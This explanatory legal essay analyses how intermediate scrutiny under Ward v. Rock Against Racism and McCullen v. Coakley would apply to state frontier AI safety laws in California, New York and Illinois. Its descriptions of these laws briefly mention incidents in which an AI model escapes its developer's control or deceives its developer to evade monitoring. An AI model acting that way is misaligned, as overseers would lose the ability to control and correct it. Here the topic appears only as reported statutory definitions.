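# Intermediate scrutiny without the least-restrictive-means requirement, and what it means for AI safety laws

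## Levels of free speech review and the AI laws they would test

Intermediate scrutiny is one of the tests US courts use to decide whether a law violates the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. It applies mainly to laws that burden speech for reasons unrelated to its content, such as a limit on how loud a concert in a park may be. The government has to show that the law serves an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court held in *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989) that the law does not have to be the least restrictive way to serve that interest. When a law restricts speech because of its content, the government usually has to show that no less restrictive measure would work, and it usually loses.

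The difference matters for new AI safety laws. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and legislators have proposed stricter ones. Much of what the existing laws require is speech in the ordinary sense, such as publishing a safety plan. The stricter proposals would regulate how a company trains, stores and releases a model, and courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects those activities.

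### How courts review a law that burdens speech

A court first asks whether the law burdens speech. A building code usually doesn't, so the First Amendment usually doesn't apply to it. If the law does burden speech, the court chooses a level of review, largely based on whether the law is content-based. A law is content-based if it applies to speech because of its topic, idea or message, or if legislators adopted it for a reason tied to the message. A law that burdens speech but meets neither condition is content-neutral. After choosing the level of review, the court looks at the law's purpose and how closely the law fits it. Lawyers call this fit narrow tailoring, and the level of review determines how close it must be.

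Strict scrutiny is the most demanding level and the usual one for content-based laws. The government must prove that the law is the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest, meaning that no other effective measure would burden speech less. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government must prove that the law serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and is not substantially broader than necessary. The two tests sound alike, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) points out, but in practice strict scrutiny is very hard to satisfy and intermediate scrutiny gives the government more leeway. Rational-basis review is the weakest test and requires only a reasonable link between the law and a legitimate purpose. Under this test, the challenger has the burden of proving that no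 legitimate purpose could reasonably support the law.

Which side has the burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence, as tends to be the case for catastrophes that have not happened. Under strict or intermediate scrutiny, gaps in the legislative record (the findings, testimony and data that a government can show a court) count against the government, whereas under rational-basis review the government can rely on a reasonable guess.

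Courts applied all three levels of review in one recent case, *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. Texas requires commercial websites to verify their users' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. The trial court applied strict scrutiny and ruled against the requirement. The federal appeals court applied rational-basis review and upheld it. In June 2025, the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and also upheld it. The challengers had proposed a milder measure, filtering software that parents can install on their children's devices. The same alternative had helped defeat a federal law on sexual material online in *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), because the Court was applying strict scrutiny. In 2025 the Court accepted that filters might work as well as age checks or better, but held that Texas could still require age checks.

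The comparison is imperfect because the federal law made it a crime to post the material and the Texas law does not. The level of review also doesn't always decide the result. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent for strict scrutiny but thought the Texas law might well have passed it.

The level of review is less certain for laws that regulate conduct and burden speech only as a side effect, which courts call an incidental burden. Courts sometimes apply intermediate scrutiny to these laws and sometimes something close to rational-basis review. The Congressional Research Service describes two federal appeals courts that took different approaches on the same day in 2025. The Eighth Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny to a state law that stops health care providers from referring minors for gender transition procedures, while a Sixth Circuit panel applied rational-basis review to a state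 licensing rule for online auctioneers. A developer who persuades a court that an AI law burdens speech may therefore still not get intermediate scrutiny.

A facial challenge contests a law as a whole. In a free speech case, it succeeds if the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. In an as-applied challenge, the challenger asks the court only to stop the government from enforcing the law against them in their particular circumstances.

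### What California, New York and Illinois require

The three state laws share most of their wording, including the definitions of who must comply. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the California act in a public archive of AI laws, contains the earliest version of these definitions. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The heavier duties apply to large frontier developers. The law firm Akerman estimates that there are perhaps a dozen, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

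All three laws are about "catastrophic risk", and they define it narrowly. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
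- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model escapes the control of its developer or user.

Information that a model outputs does not count if people can already find it in much the same form outside an AI model. That exclusion shows the drafters knew that some of the danger they had in mind lies in what a model tells people.

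California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the company decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, how it responds, how it uses outside assessors, how it secures unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and how it handles risks from using its own models internally. The company, not the state, sets the danger thresholds and chooses the safeguards. Every frontier developer must also publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on it. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments to this report, and must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from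 internal use.

Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Such incidents include a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers.

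A large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Failing to follow its own framework is also a violation, so a developer that promises there to guard its weights in a certain way, and then doesn't, has broken the law even though the law itself doesn't require that method. The developer can change the promise, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

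New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate (2026), replaced the original text with text very close to California's law. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is shorter, at 72 hours, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A new office in the Department of Financial Services administers the law and may also consider more reporting and publication requirements, so the burden on speech could grow without a new statute.

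Unlike California, New York bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. The statement covers names, addresses, major owners and contact details, and a company without one can owe $1,000 a day. This requirement looks a little like a license, but the section, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, gives the office no express power to reject a filing because it thinks a model is unsafe.

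Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has a filing rule similar to New York's and the same penalties. It also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duty to have a framework starts a year later. The act is unusual in requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting January 1, 2028. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor gets access to unredacted documents. The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the act's framework and transparency rules, where it has departed from them, and how good its internal controls are. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The audit checks whether a company does what it has said it does, so a company that faithfully follows a weak framework could pass.

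| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Filing needed to operate | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
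| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

These are mostly duties to publish, to report and (in Illinois) to undergo audits. None of the three laws lets an official stop a model's release, and none sets a safety level that a model has to reach.

### The stronger duties in bills and proposals

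Other bills would have gone much further. The most fully drafted example is California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to set up cybersecurity protections against theft and misuse of the model, including its weights, and build a way to shut it down completely. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not have released the model.

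SB 53 requires a company to describe how it secures its model weights and to follow that description, whereas SB 1047 would have required reasonable protection regardless of what the company had published. The penalties also differed in scale. Under SB 1047, penalties for serious violations could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for repeat violations. For a model that used $100 million of computing power, the maximum for a first violation would have been $10 million. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, not by how risky their use was.

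Some of these ideas came back the following year. The law firm Steptoe, in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, notes that earlier proposals in the session that produced SB 53 included third-party audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI systems. Neither is in the final act.

### The federal position

At the end of November 2026 no federal statute overrode these state laws, and the main attempts to override them had come from the executive branch, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported. An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome" national standard,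 and in July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal law already displaces some state AI rules. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would require published safety frameworks, audits and incident reports at the federal level, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. As introduced, it would also stop states from adding substantive duties for developers in those areas, but an outline that Trahan published in November would let more protective state laws stand. Senate negotiators were working on a stronger bill that would impose a duty of care on developers, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), which drew on a Reuters story. They had published no text by mid-September.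 Any of these bills would still face a free speech challenge if it became law, because the First Amendment binds Congress as well as the states.

### What a developer could argue

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has already sued over two state AI laws. One is California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026), a federal judge refused in March 2026 to block the law while the case continued, but warned that xAI might still win in the end. The company's appeal was pending in June. The other suit challenged Colorado's 2024 AI law. The Justice Department joined that suit, and Colorado replaced the law before any court had ruled. The law firm Akerman thinks SB 315 is also likely to face a First Amendment challenge, most probably over its disclosure duties, but that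 its drafters wrote it with such a challenge in mind.

A developer who brings that case can concede that AI-assisted weapons are dangerous, accept the state's purpose, and propose a less restrictive alternative, meaning a measure that would serve the same purpose with a smaller burden on speech. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group that opposed SB 315, urged Illinois to follow Virginia and Connecticut and study independent verification before requiring it. A company could also propose confidential reports to a state agency in place of public ones. Or it could cite California's legislative findings, in which the legislature acknowledged that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily but found that not all of them reported enough. Would naming a milder measure like one of these defeat the law?

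## How Ward v. Rock Against Racism dropped the requirement

The existence of a less restrictive alternative could defeat an AI safety law if a court treated the law as content-based, but usually not if the court treated it as content-neutral. *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), a U.S. Supreme Court case about loud concerts in Central Park, is the leading authority on content-neutral laws. The Court built on three earlier cases, about a burned draft card, a tent camp near the White House and an open house at an air base.

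### From "essential" to "less effectively"

On March 31, 1966, David O'Brien burned his draft registration certificate on the steps of the South Boston Courthouse, in front of a crowd that included FBI agents. He told the jury that he wanted other people to reconsider their positions on the draft and the armed forces. The jury convicted him under a 1965 amendment that made it a crime to knowingly destroy or mutilate a draft certificate. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction. It assumed that burning the card was partly a form of speech, and set four conditions for a law that regulates conduct and burdens speech as a side effect:

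- the law is within the government's constitutional power;
- it furthers an important or substantial interest;
- that interest is unrelated to suppressing expression;
- the burden on speech is "no greater than is essential" to the interest.

The fourth condition sounds like a requirement to use the least restrictive means, and Chief Justice Earl Warren seemed to apply it that way. He wrote that the Court could see no alternative that would protect the certificates more precisely and narrowly. An obvious alternative was to rely on an existing regulation that required men to carry their certificates at all times. Breaking it was already a crime, and the appeals court had concluded that the amendment served no valid purpose. Warren replied that the two rules protected overlapping but different interests. For example, a person who destroyed someone else's certificate would violate the amendment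 but not the regulation.

Warren had also defined the government's interest as keeping issued certificates available, and it is hard to think of a rule that serves that interest more exactly than a ban on destroying them. He therefore didn't have to decide whether a law would still be valid if a milder measure worked slightly less well.

That question came up in *Clark v. Community for Creative Non-Violence* (1984). A group protesting homelessness had a permit to put up symbolic tent cities for about 150 people in Lafayette Park, across from the White House, and on the National Mall. The National Park Service refused to let the protesters sleep in the tents because its rules allowed camping only in designated campgrounds. The appeals court ruled six to five for the protesters and suggested that the Park Service could protect the parks by limiting the size, length or frequency of demonstrations.

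The Supreme Court reversed that decision, seven to two. Justice Byron White wrote that the suggestions amounted to a disagreement with the Park Service about how much protection the parks needed, and that judges had neither the authority nor the competence to settle it. He admitted that the ban might be clumsy, and that forbidding tents and all-night vigils altogether might have worked better. But he thought it was enough that the parks would be "more exposed to harm" without the ban than with it.

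White also brought together two tests that courts had stated separately, the *O'Brien* test for conduct that expresses a message and the test for time, place or manner rules. The second test requires a rule to have a justification unrelated to content, be narrowly tailored to a significant interest, and leave people ample other ways to communicate. White thought there was little or no difference between the tests. He reasoned that a time, place or manner rule can limit speech directly, so it would be odd to apply a higher standard to a rule about conduct that limits speech only as a side effect. A state defending a rule about how a developer stores model weights could use the same reasoning.

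A year later the Court gave "essential" a much weaker meaning. In 1972 the commander of Hickam Air Force Base in Hawaii barred a man named Albertini from the base after he and a companion destroyed government property there. Albertini returned in 1981 for the base's annual open house, where his friends demonstrated against the nuclear arms race while he only took photographs. In *United States v. Albertini* (1985), the Court held by six votes to three that the First Amendment did not prevent his conviction for returning. The commander could have let him in and removed him if he caused trouble, but the Court held that the military didn't have to wait for him to do so. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that a burden on speech is no greater than essential so long as the rule promotes a substantial interest that "would be achieved less effectively" without it.

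In ordinary English, a burden is not essential if a lighter one would do, so a court would have to compare the rule with milder rules. Under O'Connor's definition, the court compares the rule with having no rule at all, so almost any rule that does some good will pass.

### The noise at the bandshell

Rock Against Racism, an association that promoted antiracist views, held a yearly program of speeches and rock music at the Naumberg Bandshell in Central Park from 1979 to 1986. The sound reached apartments just beyond the park and the nearby Sheep Meadow, which New York City had set aside for quiet activities such as reading and walking. Park users and residents complained about the noise over several years, and when police cut the power at one concert, the audience turned hostile.

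Before the 1984 concert, city officials met the organizers and set volume limits. They monitored the sound at the edge of the concert ground, and it exceeded the limits for long periods despite repeated warnings and two citations. The city eventually cut the power, and the audience became abusive.

The city refused a permit for the next concert, Rock Against Racism sued, and the two sides agreed on a permit. The city then began writing rules for everyone who used the bandshell. It also had to deal with performers who were too quiet for their audiences. They had poor equipment, or technicians who didn't know how to mix sound outdoors, which means balancing the instruments and voices. Some tried to make up for a bad mix by turning up the volume. One technician at one board controls both the mix and the volume, so the city couldn't easily take over one without the other.

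City officials rejected a fixed decibel limit because the same sound level affects listeners differently depending on the air temperature, the foliage and the size of the audience. They also rejected having a city technician operate each performer's own equipment, because the technician might have had trouble with unfamiliar and perhaps inadequate equipment. In March 1986 the city instead required all performers to use a sound system and technician that it supplied.

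Rock Against Racism obtained a court order that let it use its own equipment that May. It was the only performer that season to do so, and its concert again drew complaints. After a five-day trial, the judge upheld the sound rule. He found that the other performers, whose music ranged from grand opera to salsa and reggae, were all pleased with the city's system. The city's technician let them decide the mix, and officials consulted them before turning the volume down.

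### Why the three milder measures didn't matter

The federal appeals court for New York reversed the trial judge in the Second Circuit's *Rock Against Racism v. Ward* (1988). It held that a content-neutral rule had to be the "least intrusive" one reasonably necessary, and cited *O'Brien* for this, although it also quoted O'Connor's looser definition from *Albertini*. The court accepted that New York could limit the volume but thought the city could do so without controlling the mix. It named three ways:

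- tell the band's own technician to stay below a specified volume;
- install a device that limits the volume;
- as a last resort, cut the power.

The city lost because it had not proved that its own rule was the least intrusive way to limit the volume.

The city had already tried volume limits and cutting the power, with bad results. In the transcript of *Benjamin R. Ward v. Rock Against Racism*, the city's lawyer, Leonard Koerner, opened his Supreme Court argument by objecting that the Second Circuit had ignored the history behind the rule. The Court could have relied heavily on that history and ruled for the city on fairly narrow grounds, though it would still have had to address the volume limiter.

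Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for five justices, held that the Second Circuit was wrong to go through "all the available or imagined alternative means" in search of the least intrusive one. A content-neutral rule has to be narrowly tailored, but it doesn't have to be the least restrictive means. Kennedy thought the three measures showed only that the appeals judges disagreed with the city about how much control it needed and how to get it, and that courts should defer to the city's reasonable judgment on both. A sixth justice agreed only with the result, and three dissented.

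A recent precedent, *Boos v. Barry* (1988), supported Rock Against Racism. The Court had held there that a rule was not narrowly tailored because a less restrictive alternative was readily available. Kennedy answered in footnote 6 that the rule in *Boos*, which banned signs critical of foreign governments, was content-based, so the Court had applied strict scrutiny and required a closer fit.

Kennedy also had to address a 1987 case in which the Supreme Court had affirmed, without a full opinion, a Seventh Circuit decision that used the least-restrictive-alternative approach. He replied that the Court had endorsed only the result, which also rested on other grounds. The Second Circuit may have been wrong, but the law before *Ward* was less clear than Kennedy suggested.

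### The two-part test

In place of the least restrictive means, Kennedy required the government to meet two conditions:

1. The government would achieve its interest less effectively without the rule.
2. The rule does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. A substantial part of the burden may not fall on speech without helping to achieve the government's goal.

Suppose a city gets 100 noise complaints every summer. It bans amplifiers in a park after 9 p.m., and complaints fall to 10. A ban starting at 10 p.m. would have reduced them to 15. If the city had to use the least restrictive means, a court would have to decide whether the later ban was effective enough. Under Kennedy's test, the city meets the first condition because its ban reduced complaints from 100 to 10. If the city also banned quiet acoustic guitars, which had caused no complaints, it could fail the second condition.

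The bandshell rule met the first condition because Rock Against Racism's concerts had drawn complaints when the group ran its own sound. The city also wanted to help performers who were too quiet. Rock Against Racism had never had that problem, but this didn't matter because Kennedy judged the rule by its effect on everyone who used the bandshell. White had reasoned similarly in *Clark*, where he considered all the other groups that might ask to camp in the parks.

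The second condition was harder for the city to meet, because the city was mainly concerned with volume but its technician also controlled the mix. Kennedy wrote that Rock Against Racism's objection would have had "considerable force" if the rule had seriously interfered with the sound performers wanted, but he relied on the trial judge's finding that the technician followed the performers' wishes.

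In his dissent, Justice Thurgood Marshall challenged that answer. He argued that if the city's technician always followed the performers' wishes about the mix, the city had no clear reason to put its own technician at the board. The city had conceded that a confrontation over volume was just as possible with its technician at the board as with one sitting beside the band's technician. But if the city did need to operate the board to control the sound, Marshall argued, it could not be following all of the performers' wishes.

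Marshall also warned that a city could now ban all handbills on the ground that a ban is the most effective way to prevent litter. Kennedy replied in footnote 7 that such a ban would still fail, because it would suppress a great deal of speech that causes no litter, fraud or other harm. A law can therefore fail the second condition even if it achieves its purpose. The bandshell rule, by contrast, dealt with the source of the noise and let the concerts go on. Kennedy also cited *Frisby v. Schultz* (1988), in which the Court had said that a complete ban can be narrowly tailored only if each activity it covers is itself a proper target.

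### Are judges too poorly placed to compare policies?

Kennedy deferred to the city partly because of White's argument in *Clark* that judges are not park managers. The choice between a volume limiter and a city technician depends on acoustics, crowds and policing, and park officials know more about these than an appeals court does.

Marshall, who had also dissented in *Clark*, thought this gave officials too much credit. He argued that even officials with no wish to censor anyone have a reason to overregulate, because the general public has more political power than the people who want to demonstrate in a park. The Park Service had tightened its rule on sleeping after the same homelessness group won an earlier case, and at least one powerful group had urged it to.

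In *Ward*, Marshall had more direct evidence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae supporting Petitioners* (1988) supported New York. But Marshall pointed out that, according to the brief, the National Park Service, which had experience with thousands of events, controlled noise by measuring sound at the edge of an event, talking to the organizers and, if necessary, turning off the power. He therefore found it hard to believe that these methods were impractical in New York.

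New York had a good reply, since it had used much the same methods in 1984 and the crowd had become abusive. But that reply depends on evidence about how a milder measure performed. If judges can assess such evidence, it is less clear why they should avoid comparing alternatives altogether.

Tassot, then a law student at the University of Chicago, later made the same point in *Restoring Less-Speech-Restrictive Alternatives After Ward v Rock Against Racism* (1997). He argued that courts already interfere in the management of parks when they check that the rules are content-neutral. He accepted that judges have limited expertise and should not, for instance, order a city to experiment with other policies, but he thought they could still ask why the city had passed over an obvious alternative.

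### Is there always a milder alternative?

Kennedy also argued that a rule should not fail just because someone can imagine a less burdensome one. This argument is strong when a rule contains a number, because a noise limit could nearly always be a decibel higher, or a curfew a few minutes later. The AI laws contain numbers too, such as deadlines for reporting incidents. If a court treated these deadlines as content-neutral, a developer could not defeat New York's 72-hour deadline merely by pointing to California's 15-day one.

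Marshall's position was less extreme than the one Kennedy attacked, though he didn't state it consistently. He began by saying that the government had always been required to adopt the least intrusive restriction necessary. A few pages later, he described the earlier cases as weighing how much more effective the chosen rule was against how much more it burdened speech. Under that second test, a city could choose a rule that burdened speech slightly more than the alternative if it worked much better.

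Marshall's main example was *Schneider v. State* (1939), in which the Court struck down bans on handing out leaflets in the street. He accepted that a ban was the most effective way to prevent litter. The cities could instead punish people who littered, which would work less well but leave everyone else free to hand out leaflets. In *Ward*, New York already had an alternative in its general noise ordinance, but it told the Court that it did not punish violations because the lawsuits would cost too much and take too long.

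Tassot left open how closely courts should examine alternatives, but thought that even a review limited to obvious ones would protect speech much better than the approach most federal appeals courts were taking. Under such a review, a city could explain why it had rejected an obvious alternative, and would not have to refute every alternative a lawyer could propose. It might be hard to say which alternatives are obvious, but punishing litterers and enforcing an existing noise law surely are.

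### Are neutral rules less dangerous?

The Court also treats content-neutral rules as less of a threat to free speech. If a law singles out a message, judges have reason to suspect that officials want to suppress it. New York's rule applied to opera and rock alike, and even Marshall agreed that it was content-neutral. Kennedy mostly took the difference between the two levels of review as settled and didn't argue at length that neutral rules deserve more trust.

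Marshall objected in *Clark* that a rule can silence everyone equally and still do a lot of damage. He added that neutral rules often hurt poor speakers most; a ban on leaflets, for example, matters little to someone who can afford to advertise.

Tassot drew on several legal scholars. Martin Redish pointed out that content-based and content-neutral restrictions both reduce the amount of information people receive. Geoffrey Stone imagined a law that banned all speeches, leaflets, newspapers and broadcasts, which would be neutral but would end public communication. Elena Kagan, then a law professor, argued that neutral laws can also conceal an improper motive. In Tassot's example, a town that disliked Jehovah's Witnesses could ban all leaflets instead of just their magazine.

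The law Stone describes would fail under *Ward* because it would burden a vast amount of harmless speech and leave people no other ways to communicate. The objection about motive is harder to answer. Officials who ignore an easy and less burdensome option may prefer convenience, or they may want to silence someone. A court that doesn't ask why they ignored it misses useful evidence of their motive.

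Marshall also thought the bandshell rule was a prior restraint, a rule that forbids speech before it occurs. He compared the city's monopoly on sound equipment to the English government's monopoly on printing presses in the 16th and 17th centuries. Kennedy replied that the rule let officials control a performance's volume but not forbid the performance in advance. If releasing an AI model counts as speech, a law that let officials block a release would be harder to defend on that ground.

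### Measuring excess without comparing alternatives

Marshall's hardest question was how a court can tell whether a rule burdens substantially more speech than necessary if it can't consider what else would have worked.

According to Tassot, almost all federal appeals courts avoided the problem by largely ignoring the second condition. In 1990 the Second Circuit upheld a ban on amplifiers on New York subway platforms. A street musician had proposed an 85-decibel limit, which the transit authority could have enforced with sound meters. The court replied that less restrictive alternatives had no part in the analysis. In 1991 the Eighth Circuit similarly upheld a county's ban on soliciting drivers in the road. The challengers' expert had offered an eight-point plan for soliciting safely, but the court thought it enough that the county had shown the practice was dangerous.

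The D.C. Circuit gave the second condition more weight. In 1992 it ruled for a man who handed out religious leaflets near the Vietnam Veterans Memorial, where the Park Service had banned leaflets to preserve a tranquil atmosphere. He had been standing on sidewalks beside busy streets, out of sight of the memorial. The same year it ruled for a protester who had broken a 60-decibel limit by playing a drum in Lafayette Park. The court reasoned that the park was already noisy. In 1995 it struck down a ban on asking for donations on the National Mall, as applied to people taking part in authorized events. This time the court did name a milder measure, allowing requests for donations within a limited area.

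The two conditions make more sense if a court separates the speech that causes the problem from the speech that doesn't. Kennedy told courts to defer to the government about how to control music that is too loud, but they still have to check how much harmless speech the rule burdens. For example, the court didn't have to design a better rule to see that the leaflets near the memorial disturbed nobody.

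This doesn't fully answer Marshall. A ban on handbills burdens more speech than necessary only if the city can deal with litterers while leaving other people alone. If it can't, the burden on harmless leaflets is necessary in the ordinary sense. Kennedy's example therefore seems to depend on a less restrictive alternative, though he doesn't mention one.

Tassot suggested that courts should examine alternatives whenever a rule bans an entire medium of speech in a place, such as all leafleting in a park. Such bans are the most likely to affect harmless speech, so the proposal fits footnote 7 well. It would miss some rules that burden harmless speech without banning a medium, such as the decibel limit in Lafayette Park. It also wouldn't settle how much work the government must do before rejecting a milder measure, which the Supreme Court took up in *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014).

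## What McCullen v. Coakley put back

In 2007 Massachusetts made it a crime to stand on a public sidewalk within 35 feet of an abortion clinic's entrance or driveway. All nine Supreme Court justices voted against the law in *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), but only five, including Chief Justice John Roberts, joined the majority opinion, which he wrote. Roberts treated the law as content-neutral and repeated the rule from *Ward* that such a law doesn't have to be the least restrictive means. He then listed milder measures and faulted Massachusetts for not using them, which looks a lot like the Second Circuit's approach when it ruled against New York's sound rule. Lower courts have disagreed about how much he changed.

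### The people behind the painted line

The 2007 law replaced a milder one from 2000, which set an 18-foot zone around clinic entrances and driveways. Inside the zone, nobody could come within six feet of another person to offer a leaflet, show a sign or give counseling without that person's consent. A separate provision made it a crime to block anyone from entering or leaving a clinic.

At legislative hearings, Attorney General Martha Coakley played a video of apparent violations and called the six-foot rule unenforceable. Captain William Evans of the Boston police testified that his officers had made about five arrests at the city's Planned Parenthood clinic and that the few prosecutions had failed. The area was so crowded that officers couldn't tell whether someone had approached a patient deliberately or whether the patient had consented. Evans said a fixed zone would "make our job so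 much easier."

The legislature gave him one. The new law exempted people going in or out of the clinic, clinic staff doing their jobs, public workers such as police officers, and pedestrians on their way somewhere else. Anyone else who knowingly stood in the zone during business hours, even in silence, risked up to three months in prison for a first offense and up to two and a half years for a later one.

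Eleanor McCullen and the other challengers practiced what they called sidewalk counseling. They approached women outside clinics, offered them leaflets and talked quietly about alternatives to abortion. The zone at the Boston clinic kept McCullen off a 56-foot stretch of sidewalk. She often couldn't tell patients from passersby before they reached the zone. If she had started a conversation, she had to break it off at the edge, which she thought made her look suspicious. At the clinics in Worcester and Springfield, most patients came by car, and the zones kept counselors too far from the driveways to offer drivers a leaflet.

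McCullen believed she had persuaded about 80 women not to have abortions since the law changed, but said she was reaching far fewer people than before. Another counselor, Jean Zarrella, estimated that she had about 100 successful conversations before 2007 and none afterward. These are the challengers' own estimates, but Massachusetts did not refute them.

The state pointed out that the challengers could still chant and hold up signs from outside the zone. Roberts answered that they wanted personal conversations and were not protesters, and that their message would not reach a woman who could see and hear only loud opponents of abortion. He added that people have long spread ideas by talking and handing out leaflets on public sidewalks, so a law that makes this harder imposes an especially significant burden on speech.

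### Why the zones failed

Massachusetts easily met *Ward*'s first condition, that the government would achieve its interest less effectively without the rule. Roberts wrote that the zones clearly served public safety and access to the clinics. The state lost on the second condition because the zones burdened substantially more speech than necessary.

He began with how unusual the law was. Nobody in the case could name another state with fixed zones around abortion clinics, although five localities had similar rules. This didn't make the law invalid, but it made Roberts suspect that Massachusetts had given up on other options too easily. He went through the problems the state had described and found a milder tool for each:

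- For deliberate obstruction, the state already had its own ban, which the challengers did not contest. It could also copy the federal Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances Act, which punishes people who use force, threats or physical obstruction against patients and staff. About a dozen states had done so.
- For harassment, it could consider a rule like New York City's, which makes it a crime to follow and harass someone within 15 feet of a clinic.
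- For blocked driveways, it could use local traffic ordinances.
- For people who kept causing trouble, it could ask a court for an injunction, an order addressed to those people in particular.
- For crowds that blocked an entrance without meaning to, it could let the police order them to disperse and stay away for a limited time.

Roberts put particular weight on injunctions. A judge can fit an injunction to the dispute, and it restricts people because of what they have already done, whereas the zones also kept out people who had done nothing wrong. In 1994 the Court had upheld a 36-foot zone at a Florida clinic, slightly larger than the one in Massachusetts, but it was part of an injunction that a state court had issued after a milder order against the same protesters failed.

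The state's evidence of crowding was also limited, coming mainly from the Boston clinic on Saturday mornings. Roberts thought that a problem at one clinic once a week could hardly justify a 35-foot zone at every clinic in the state.

Massachusetts replied that it had tried other approaches and they hadn't worked. Roberts found that the state could not name any prosecution under its other laws in at least 17 years, and that the last injunctions it cited dated from the 1990s. The state also hadn't shown that it had considered methods that worked elsewhere. It had tried one milder measure, the six-foot rule, and a police captain testified about why it failed, but this was not enough because the state had left more obvious tools unused.

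The state also argued that prosecutors would struggle to prove that someone had blocked a clinic on purpose. Roberts doubted this because Evans had testified that his officers knew "all the players down there," and Coakley had filmed what she considered clear violations. If an officer ordered a person to move and the person refused, the intent would be obvious. Roberts agreed with Evans that fixed zones would make police work easier, but he held that to show narrow tailoring, the government must demonstrate that measures burdening substantially less speech would fail to achieve its interests, "not simply that the chosen route is easier."

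### Violations that are hard to detect

Massachusetts relied on *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), in which the Court upheld a Tennessee law against campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place on election day. Tennessee's zone was almost three times as deep as Massachusetts's. Its law was also content-based, since it singled out campaign speech, and the leading opinion upheld it under strict scrutiny. It seems odd that Massachusetts should lose under intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to satisfy.

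Roberts explained that the difference was how easily the police could detect violations. Voter intimidation and election fraud are hard to detect, so laws that punish them catch only the most blatant cases. Tennessee also generally kept police officers away from the polls to avoid pressuring voters, so many violations would have gone unnoticed. By contrast, a person who blocks a clinic door does so in plain view, and the police were already watching the clinics in Massachusetts. Tennessee could also point to long experience, because every state restricted activity around polling places.

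A government can therefore justify a broad preventive rule if it can explain why punishing violations afterward would not work. Some AI safety duties would fit that argument better than the clinic zones did. An outsider can't easily see whether a developer has skipped a test or left its model weights poorly guarded, and once someone has stolen the weights, a fine does little to recover them. A state would still need evidence for this argument, and it could not cite a history nearly as long as that of restrictions around polling places.

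### How McCullen fits with Ward

Roberts quoted *Ward* as good law, so he can't have meant to bring back the least-restrictive-means requirement. Yet in *Ward*, Kennedy had criticized the Second Circuit for going through alternatives, and Roberts went through at least five. Kennedy joined Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion instead of Roberts's. Scalia thought the Massachusetts law was content-based and expressly took no position on whether it was narrowly tailored.

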